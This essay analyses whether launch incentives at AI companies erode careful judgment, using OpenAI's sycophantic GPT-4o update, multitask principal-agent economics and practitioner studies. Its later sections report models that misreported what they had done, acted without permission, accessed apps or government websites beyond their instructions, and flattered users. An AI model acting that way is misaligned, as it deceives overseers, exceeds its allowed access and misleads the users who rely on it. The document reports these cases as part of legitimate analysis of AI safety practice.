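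The conflict became clearer after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI was under greater competitive pressure than ever. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) also reported the 5% goal and said that OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement.

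In a later memo, Altman told staff to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Those signals included one-click feedback of the kind that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The Journal reported that relying on such feedback had greatly increased the number of daily users, and that Altman believed the company had since dealt with its worst effects. ChatGPT still missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

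### Why OpenAI launched the update

Supporters of the structural critique can point out that HH stood out partly on a metric the product team already wanted to raise. When testers objected, those who favoured the launch had a favourable result to cite. In a similar earlier episode, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. The idea lapsed and returned months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. Incentives may not fully explain the delay, because some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorous enough.

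The evidence about motives in April is thinner. The 5% goal came six months after the launch, so it can show what OpenAI valued later but cannot have influenced the decision. Neither account shows that anyone's pay or promotion depended on HH, or identifies who approved it. The testers did voice their doubts, so if incentives caused the harm, they did so by making managers less willing to heed those doubts.

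OpenAI says its evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy and its A/B tests lacked the right signals. If so, managers who cared only about users' welfare might have made the same mistake, because every figure they saw was good. The company also says that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year earlier, which would help explain why nobody had made testing for sycophancy a priority.

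But someone had to decide which tests to build first. OpenAI had already written a rule against sycophancy, and a competitor had been testing for it for about three years. Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when the company's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A test can be missing because of incentives, if a company measures what helps it grow before what might hold back a launch. It can also be missing because of ordinary backlog, and OpenAI was working on sycophancy tests when it released HH.

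A sceptic would say the launch looks wrong only in hindsight. Testers often have doubts, and the public knows about these ones because the update failed. Perhaps someone felt that each earlier update was slightly off too, and nothing came of it. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said some users even liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). If the testers raised no concern about GG, they missed a version that was also too flattering.

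The problems with the update are easier to see in hindsight, which excuses the launch more than it excuses the failure to investigate the testers' doubts further. As the soft-flag calculation showed, a doubt can justify a short delay even when most doubts are false alarms. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so waiting a few more days would probably have caused little disruption. But expecting a subtle update would also have made serious harm seem unlikely, so managers could reasonably have thought that little was at stake either way.

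### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence on whether the testers' doubts seem important only in hindsight would be a record, written before launch, of what testers thought of each earlier update. Their unease about HH should have stood out if they had been content with the other updates, but managers could have learned very little from it if testers had objected to nearly all of them. Five updates are too few for a reliable error rate, but testers' notes on the many candidate versions OpenAI rejects before launch would help.

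To find out whether incentives mattered, an investigator could compare decisions in which testers had similar doubts but the return rates differed. If managers held back a version when its return rate was flat, but released an equally disliked one when its return rate rose, that would suggest that how seriously they took the testers depended on growth. Messages from the launch discussion and the criteria in managers' performance reviews could show this more directly. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what thresholds the update had to meet, but neither OpenAI's account nor the Times investigation includes the answers.

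The pressure to please users plainly outlasted the rollback, so a better test for sycophancy may not be enough to prevent it. OpenAI would also have to hold back a version that scored badly on that test even if users kept returning to it. GPT-5 is some evidence that it would, since OpenAI released a less validating model even though this somewhat reduced engagement. But The Information reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT's growth had slowed after GPT-5, and that OpenAI's leaders credited its recovery to the next two updates, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks. A warm chatbot need not be sycophantic, however, and users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected.

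The missing test is the best-supported part of the explanation so far, because both accounts confirm it. It doesn't explain why managers gave more weight to trial users' clicks than to the impressions of staff whose job was to notice problems that clicks wouldn't reveal. Because return rates were important, incentives could plausibly have influenced that choice, but nobody has shown that the managers would have decided differently without them.

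### Blocking a launch on judgment and adding a metric

OpenAI promised two fixes. It would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch checks and allow qualitative evidence alone to block a launch.

A sycophancy test gives managers a number to weigh against a good A/B result, and staff can run it on every update without having to persuade anyone that they have noticed a problem. But it detects only the fault its designers had in mind. A later update that gradually discouraged users from seeing their friends, but never praised a bad idea, could pass the test and do well with trial users. A tester who found it unsettling would then, like the testers of HH, have only their doubts to set against favourable metrics. The test could also miss subtler sycophancy. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, said that GPT-4o had been very bad at being a sycophant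 and that more skilful flattery was likely to follow.

OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative grounds covers faults that nobody has measured yet, but it is also easier to break unnoticed. Someone must decide which doubts are serious enough to block a launch, and a manager under pressure for growth can always conclude that a particular doubt is not. An outsider can ask to see the results of a sycophancy test, but has no simple way to learn how many testers' objections the company overruled last year.

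According to the Times, OpenAI's main conclusion from the HH episode was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Its later publications show more progress on measurement than on judgment. In October 2025 it added tests of emotional reliance and mental health to GPT-5's published safety results. Another AI model grades the responses in these tests by checking whether they break OpenAI's policies.

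### Whether OpenAI has since held a launch on qualitative grounds

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it stopped any launch on testers' impressions alone. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company dropped the release in September after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that both findings came from evaluations. The researchers therefore had measurements to support their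 concerns, which the testers of HH did not.

The decision still fits part of what OpenAI promised in 2025, since poor results on honesty helped to stop a launch even though the model was more capable than its predecessors. But OpenAI's incentives had also changed. It had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation, and had paused the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. By then, a launch that went wrong could have harmed OpenAI far more than a delay.

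OpenAI may also have held back smaller updates on testers' advice without announcing it. Staff choose among many candidates before each release, and the public rarely hears about the ones they reject.

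## Why rewarding measured work reduces unmeasured work

The GPT-4o case does not show whether incentives influenced the managers who released the update. The critique's second premise is the more general claim that staff respond to whatever their employer rewards. Economists and psychologists have studied this for decades in factories, schools and universities. Their findings help predict when a reward for shipping would make an engineer less careful.

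### Kerr's folly and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the "folly" of rewarding A while hoping for B. A university does this if it hopes for good teaching but promotes lecturers for their research. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), Kerr urged organisations to reward the behaviour they wanted. An AI company would commit the same folly if it promoted people for launches while hoping they would think hard about each one.

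Two well-known laws concern the measure itself. One comes from Charles Goodhart, a chief adviser to the Bank of England, who was writing about monetary policy. Goodhart (2006) words it as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise whenever a certain kind of deposit grows, so it limits those deposits. Banks can then invent a new kind of account that escapes the limit, and the old deposits no longer help predict prices. People more often quote a simpler version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which McIntyre (2000) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin.

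According to Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the more officials rely on "any quantitative social indicator" for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, an employment office judged its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

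The critique of AI organisations is mainly about the neglect of work that nobody counts. For example, engineers rewarded for the number of products they launch might ship three real products but stop asking whether any of them could hurt someone. Their launch count would still be accurate. This is a different problem from engineers splitting one launch into three to raise their count, which would then no longer show how much they had done.

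### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of the problem. It begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

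The model has an employer and a worker, whom economists call the principal and the agent. The worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Events run in this order:

1. The employer offers a wage made up of a fixed amount and a rate for each unit of measured performance.
2. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task, weighing the pay against the personal cost of the effort. Luck affects the measurements, so performance pay is partly a gamble, and a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept it.
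3. The employer receives the value of all the work, measured or not.

The employer can predict how the worker will respond, so the best rate is the one that gives the two of them the most combined value after subtracting the costs of effort and risk.

The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for doing a little more just equals the added strain. That strain can depend on how much the worker does of other tasks. A teacher who has spent the afternoon drilling pupils for a test finds it harder to spend the evening commenting on essays. When tasks compete in this way, a higher reward for one leads the worker to do more of it, which makes the others harder, so the worker does less of them.

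Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best rate when the employer can measure one task (task 1) but not the other (task 2):

rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more work on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of extra work on each task rises as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much extra work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work is lost for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further when the measurement is noisy (a high σ²) or the worker dislikes risk (a high r).

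In an extreme case, it is best to offer no bonus for the measured work. Suppose a builder renovating a house cares only about total hours and not about how they are divided. With any bonus for finishing on time, the builder will spend every hour on speed and none on courtesy, detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why home renovation contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays can be very disruptive. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can check the quality, and contracts for them commonly include bonuses or penalties for timing.

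A fixed price works only if the builder would do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take pleasure in their work up to a point and that teachers want to teach more than the test covers, so their model already allows for conscientious staff.

### An engineer who ships and judges

Suppose an engineer splits effort between shipping, *s*, and careful judgment, *j*. The company rewards shipping at a rate *b*. It pays nothing for judgment, but the engineer wants to judge well, and that wish is worth *m* per unit of effort. The engineer's payoff is:

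b·s + m·j − ½(s² + j²) − ½·s·j

The first two terms are the benefits. The term ½(s² + j²) is the cost of effort, which rises faster as the engineer does more of either task. The last term, ½·s·j, is the additional cost of doing both, so more effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly.

The engineer adds effort until a little more of either kind would leave the payoff unchanged. Differentiating the payoff with respect to *s* and then *j* gives two conditions:

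b − s − ½j = 0

m − j − ½s = 0

Rearranging the second gives j = m − ½s, so each unit of shipping reduces judgment by half a unit. Solving the two together gives s = (4b − 2m)/3 and j = (4m − 2b)/3. Setting m = 1 gives the following results.

| Reward for shipping (b) | Shipping (s) | Judgment (j) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

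When the reward for shipping doubles, the engineer puts three times as much effort into shipping and none into judgment, despite caring about good judgment just as much as before. Total effort rises by half, so a manager would see the engineer working harder.

The result depends on the two tasks competing. Without the last term of the payoff, judgment would stay at 1 whatever the company paid for shipping. If the last term were positive, so that shipping made judging easier, judgment would rise from 2 to 2.33 to 2.67. In practice, shipping can make judging harder or easier. An engineer with a Friday deadline may have no time to read transcripts of odd conversations, but one who has shipped a dozen updates may know better what to look for. Because experience takes time to build up, the same reward could reduce care this month but improve the engineer's skill at judging by next year.

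A fall in judgment also doesn't prove that the company chose the wrong reward. Because there is no luck in the measurements in this example, the formula for the best reward simplifies to the value of a unit of shipping minus half the value of a unit of judgment. If shipping is worth 2 to the company and judgment is worth 1, the best reward is 1.5, even though judgment falls to 0.33. If judgment is also worth 2, the best reward is 1. The second premise of the critique can therefore be true while the fifth, that decisions are worse as a result, is false.

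### What the theory recommends

The most direct remedy is to weaken the reward for measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales but the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A large sales bonus would encourage these managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value because, unlike owners, they don't bear the loss themselves.

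The employer can also separate the tasks. In a version of the model with two identical workers, the best arrangement is for one to do the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and the other to do the tasks that are hard to measure, under weak incentives and with a lighter load. An AI company could do something similar by employing testers whose pay and promotion don't depend on launches. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work, since a person producing something can always work faster by taking less care. An engineer exercises judgment while writing code, and a tester can't do all of that afterwards. Someone must also decide whether to launch despite doubts. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had a separate job and objected to the GPT-4o update, but managers who wanted growth still made the decision.

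A third remedy is to judge people's work as a whole. According to *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (Organizations and Markets, 2015), economists usually conclude from the multitask problem that supervisors should rely at least partly on subjective, holistic evaluation, or even give up incentive pay. A manager might ask colleagues whether an engineer's doubts were well reasoned, including those that revealed no problem. Such assessments would suffer from the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors found in other expert judgments.

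An experiment described in the same article, and published in the *Southern Economic Journal* in 2015, suggests that paying by output may sometimes work better. Workers are often unsure how closely their employer can monitor them, and an employer who pays by output signals that it can monitor them well. Workers who believe the signal have less reason to neglect the rest of the job. The signal would be less convincing in an AI company whose engineers know that nobody can see how carefully they thought.

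Restrictions can also replace rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure and reward. A company that requires two weeks of testing before any launch removes some of the benefit of rushing. However, if staff have to sign a form to show they followed the rule, signing the form becomes another measured task.

Some organisations may have good reason to reward A while hoping for B. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that modern organisations, including some that Kerr criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. In the worked example, the engineer ships nothing unless the reward is above 0.5, and spends all their effort on judgment. Real engineers usually enjoy shipping, but a very cautious research group might need an incentive to ship. The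 company would then be rewarding speed because it could already rely on the group to be careful.

### A secret inspection in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple tasks such as packing clocks and alarms and fitting parts into clock mechanisms. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but checked the quality of no more than 5% of the goods and did not trace faults to individuals.

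After a baseline period, each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus and another without. Half of them got the bonus first. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target and came to roughly 40% of base pay. The target averaged 24% more than normal output. In the round without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly examined every item and recorded who had made it. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

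Output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone, but the defect rate was also 72.4% higher, equivalent to an increase from 10 mistakes per thousand opportunities to about 17. The letter alone had raised output by about 9% over the baseline, so some of the increase in speed required no money.

The effect differed greatly between factories. Workers on a fixed hourly wage produced 29% more with the bonus, and their defect rate almost doubled. Workers whose normal pay already depended on output produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant rise in defects. Hong and colleagues think these workers were already working near their limits. If that is right, an extra launch bonus might change little at a company that has long promoted people for launches, because staff would already have adjusted to that incentive. Finding no effect from the bonus would therefore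 not show that promoting people for launches had been harmless.

The experiment is strong evidence that people sacrifice unmeasured quality for money when nobody is checking. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because packing clocks gives workers little to be proud of, and the bonus was explicit and brief, whereas promotion works more slowly. But an AI release combines many people's work, so a fault that one engineer overlooked can be as hard to trace as a badly packed clock. People paid a set amount for each AI output they check face a choice even closer to that of the factory workers.

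University professors are closer to AI researchers in education and independence. De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, found that faculty members under stronger incentives to do research shifted effort from teaching to research, as the model predicts. But weaker researchers also left, and they tended to be weaker teachers. So a reward can reduce the effort a person puts into unmeasured work while improving the average quality of the staff who do it. An AI company that promotes people who ship quickly might benefit in the same way if those people also have the best judgment. If its most careful people left instead, the company would lose their judgment, and the remaining staff would also put less effort into unmeasured work.

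### Professional pride and reputation

Many engineers want to do careful work whatever their bonus. In the worked example, a stronger professional conscience increases the effort an engineer puts into judgment, but raising the shipping reward still reduces that effort. When the shipping reward is 2, an engineer with *m* = 2 puts 1.33 units into judgment, while one with *m* = 1 puts in none. Raising the reward from 1 to 2 reduces judgment by 0.67 units for both engineers.

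Reputation can be more effective, because it gives staff a reason to protect quality that nobody pays for. Hong and colleagues describe a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which academic referees earned money for reviewing papers before a deadline. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

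Other research is mixed. According to Hong and colleagues' review, paying teachers for results in Kenya and India improved the rewarded outcomes without harming other measures of learning. An earlier experiment in one of the Fujian factories found that a bonus for quantity did not affect quality, but managers there could see the quality. Hong and colleagues suspect that many studies found little distortion because the workers expected to stay in the job and knew that their employer could observe the unrewarded work.

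If so, the risk in an AI company depends on what colleagues can see. A tester who writes down a doubt that later proves right can gain a reputation for good judgment. But when an engineer notices something odd and decides not to look further, colleagues don't see that decision, so it doesn't affect the engineer's reputation.

### Whether rewards weaken the wish to do good work

The calculation so far treats the engineer's own wish to judge well as fixed, but a reward might weaken it. Psychologists call this *crowding out*, where paying people for an activity reduces their desire to do it for its own sake. In one experiment, Edward Deci paid some college students to work on an interesting puzzle and left others unpaid. Later, when no reward was on offer, the unpaid students spent more of their free time on the puzzle.

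Crowding out could make the multitask problem worse. Suppose that raising the shipping reward from 1 to 1.5 also lowers *m* from 1 to 0.8, because the engineer concludes that the company doesn't value care. Judgment then falls to 0.07 instead of 0.33. However, Deci's result concerns the activity that people were paid for. It suggests that paying engineers to ship might make them enjoy shipping less, but it isn't direct evidence about their unpaid care. It applies more directly to a company that pays testers for each doubt they raise, because the testers might stop looking for problems when the payments stop.

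Researchers still disagree about how often crowding out happens. Some of the workplace experiments that Hong and colleagues review suggest that generous pay can improve the quality of work even when pay doesn't depend on quality. In one, workers on a generous rate per item did better work. In another, people who received a high fixed wage for entering data made fewer errors but did not work faster. The workers seem to have taken more care in return for the pay. How staff interpret a reward may therefore matter as much as its size, and a launch bonus that feels like thanks could have a different effect from one that feels like pressure.

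Employers can also show people what matters without offering a bonus. *On the folly of hoping for A* argues that research on management control after Kerr increasingly treated rewards as just incentive pay and neglected the other ways companies influence behaviour. One of those ways is setting company goals, and Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) ran an experiment to test how such goals affect decisions about AI.

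### Growth goals and responsible AI

UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments in which Kirshner and Lawson compared *promotion-focused* goals, which stress success and growth, with *prevention-focused* goals, which stress avoiding losses and keeping up standards. More than 400 participants in total read about a company that had to trade an AI system's performance against fairness or the ability to explain its decisions. In one version, the company, which sold and marketed goods online, was "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" of its kind, while in another it was "maintaining its position as a well-regarded firm".

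Participants who read about an ambitious company were more willing to compromise on responsible AI and thought it less important that the system be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination. Participants with a prevention-focused goal were more likely to delay deployment to address an ethical problem, even under competitive pressure.

In the worked example's terms, a growth goal seems to lower *m*, the value people place on care, before anyone offers them a bonus. Kirshner and Lawson explain this partly by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's own aims. People whose stated aim is to avoid harm feel uneasy about releasing an unfair system, while people who aim for growth can accept the unfairness as part of succeeding. Kirshner and Lawson also suggest that one compromise makes the next easier. OpenAI's target of 5% more daily users was a growth goal of this kind, although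 we can't tell from the experiments how it affected anyone there.

The university's article draws conclusions about companies, but the participants were individuals responding to written scenarios. They had no colleagues to persuade, no users to meet and no career at stake. They may also have been guessing what such a company would want. The article reports the direction of the differences but not their size, so readers cannot tell how many launch decisions a change of goal would alter. Kirshner and Lawson nevertheless recommend that companies set prevention-focused goals for the units that design and develop AI. Those units would still have to agree on launch dates with sales and product teams, which would keep their growth targets.

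## Pressure to deploy quickly: the evidence from AI companies

Kirshner and Lawson's participants imagined working for an ambitious company. Actual employees of such companies have described their deadlines to researchers since at least 2019, and a few staff at the largest AI developers have complained publicly about the pace. These accounts are the main evidence for half of the critique's first premise, that AI organisations reward speed more than contextual judgment.

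### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The broadest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' review of research on responsible AI, meaning work to make AI systems fair, safe, private and understandable. This work often needs contextual judgment. To check whether a hiring tool underrates women, for example, someone has to decide which differences between groups matter for the job. But some of the work is routine calculation, so if companies give responsible AI low priority, that is only indirect evidence that they give judgment low priority.

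The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept the 161 peer-reviewed studies that had gathered evidence from people in industry, all published between 2019 and August 2025.

More than 120 of these papers, about three-quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Product teams set the timetable and the budget, and whoever checks for bias or privacy problems has to work within them. When time is short, they do a superficial check instead of the deeper one they know how to do. Managers assign engineers to the core model first. Leaders often resist proposals for responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch, and some staff choose better-funded projects instead. Responsible AI is hardest for startups,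 because a company struggling to survive can't easily spare anyone to work on it.

A paper counts towards the 120 if it mentions the problem, however many of its interviewees raised it, so the figure doesn't show what share of companies neglect this work or by how much. Most of the evidence is also self-reported. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. They reported observing people at work, through a method called contextual inquiry, in only three studies and ran controlled experiments in only two. Specialists in any field tend to think it deserves more time and staff, and researchers can't easily tell from an interview whether a specialist's employer is careless or has sensibly decided that something else matters more.

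All nine reviewers have themselves published studies of the kind they reviewed, and five work at Microsoft Research. Still, the complaint recurs over six years among engineers, designers and policy staff, which a few disgruntled interviewees could hardly explain.

Deng and colleagues also record progress. In the early studies, employees who tested for fairness mostly did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment, and some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". From 2023 onwards, many practitioners described established procedures and specialist jobs, and some teams looked for bias while they were still deciding what a system should do. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Some companies count good documentation towards staff performance targets.

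A company can make progress on fairness and still give it low priority. For example, a company that went from one fairness specialist for five products to four for sixty would have quadrupled its specialists, but each product would get a third of the attention it used to.

Practitioners told researchers they could win more support by pointing to regulation, the company's reputation or demand from customers. For example, some companies gave more support to work on explaining a model's decisions once customers asked for it. So priorities can change when caution benefits the company, roughly as the critique would predict.

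Most of the 161 studies examine older systems that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace is faster and the stakes may be higher.

### Why launches come first

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at how the pressure works. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology and consulting companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The names below are the study's pseudonyms.

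Product managers hold much of the power in these companies because they bring together the people, money and time that a product needs. If a fairness specialist wants a new dataset or a week to relabel an old one, a product manager usually has to find the money or time for it. Meanwhile, leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations.

A manager can agree with a specialist's concerns and still have no time in the schedule to address them. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, said that no one was antagonistic to her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time and had to launch. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would support a team that was "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

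Part of the trouble was that teams often consulted the specialists after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then even a good suggestion meant delay, whereas at the design stage it might have taken an afternoon to adopt. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought early involvement would remove most of the anger, but wondered why teams came to ethics review so late. A company could consult specialists earlier without becoming slower overall.

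Many technology companies add to the pressure by choosing a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, that every team is supposed to improve. James interned at a company that made its money from engagement, on a team that measured the benefits of adding friction, meaning steps that slow users down. To make its case, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by adding friction. James never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept favouring changes that increased engagement.

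That is a very demanding standard of proof. In the earlier worked example, most flags were false alarms, but a flag could still justify a delay. At James's company, a flag like that would have had no effect because it fell short of proof.

Some product teams also assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, often encountered this fear but said his suggestions did not reduce accuracy. Other engineers were willing to use a fairness tool but wanted to know whether they had to score 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, because the required score depended on what fairness meant for that product.

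Frequent reorganisation weakens ethics staff further. They mostly lack the authority to stop anything, so they rely on knowing whom to persuade, and they lose those relationships when managers rearrange the teams. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company, and one of the six who replied had.

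This pressure makes it personally risky to raise a concern. Companies were likely to judge people by their contribution to the headline metrics, so spending time on a concern could keep someone from being promoted, even if they didn't fear retaliation. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to have to tell the team to stop if a problem appeared near a launch, but he had neither the seniority nor the protection to do so.

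Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed the fairness team because each team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches, and a small group couldn't audit every product. The last point is fair. But he also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near or after a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

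The study is better evidence of how launch pressure works than of how common it is. Frustrated people may have been more eager to talk, but confidentiality agreements may also have kept some of the worst stories out. A few interviewees, however, worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and they mostly approved of it.

The pattern predates chatbots. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the interviewees did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Employers most commonly judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue, and the volunteers struggled to fit their responsible AI work into their performance reviews. Short development cycles also pushed people towards goals they could measure quickly. By the time Ali and colleagues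 did their interviews, more companies had created paid roles for this work, but it still competed with launch dates and headline metrics.

Employers rewarded technical complexity as well as speed at the expense of judgment. Some of the 2019 interviewees said that people gained credit for complicated solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An engineer who spends six months on an elaborate model when a simple one would do is responding to that incentive rather than to pressure to ship. Deng and colleagues include this study among their 161, so it illustrates their finding but does not independently confirm it.

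### Testing time at the frontier laboratories

Research on the companies that build the most capable models is much thinner, and most of what the public knows comes from journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests of its most powerful models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that month. GPT-4 had about six months of safety work before its release in 2023, and one person who tested it said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, also said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

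OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It may be right about the automated tests, since a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, and a week of testing in 2025 could cover more than a month did in 2023. Contextual judgment doesn't speed up in the same way, because someone still has to read the conversations, notice that something is odd and work out how to check it. When a company shortens testing, it therefore probably loses more of the concerns its testers would have raised than of the measurements they would have made.

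OpenAI's releases came quickly in 2026 as well. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a "breakneck" pace. The company launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. This doesn't prove that any of them had too little testing, since teams can test several models at once. But testers had only weeks to learn how one model had turned out before judging the next, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, their intuitions would probably improve slowly.

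### What employees said in 2026

The most detailed criticism under a real name came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). If those launches spanned his whole time there, they averaged about one every three and a half months.

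In an essay for The Atlantic explaining his decision, Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He blamed a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

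Much of this fits the structural critique, since Robinson did not accuse anyone of bad faith and described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational but longer paraphrase, he thought staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes and concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

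He also offered a rival explanation. In three and a half years he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. AI companies don't know how to work with that much care, he wrote, "but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). If he is right, a slower OpenAI with the same staff might repeat many of the same mistakes. Press accounts of the essay also mention only incidents from training and testing, not a launch that managers pushed through over a tester's objection.

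Other named critics have said less. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his resignation letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not say why he was leaving, so his remark may or may not have been about speed.

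The largest group of critics is anonymous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

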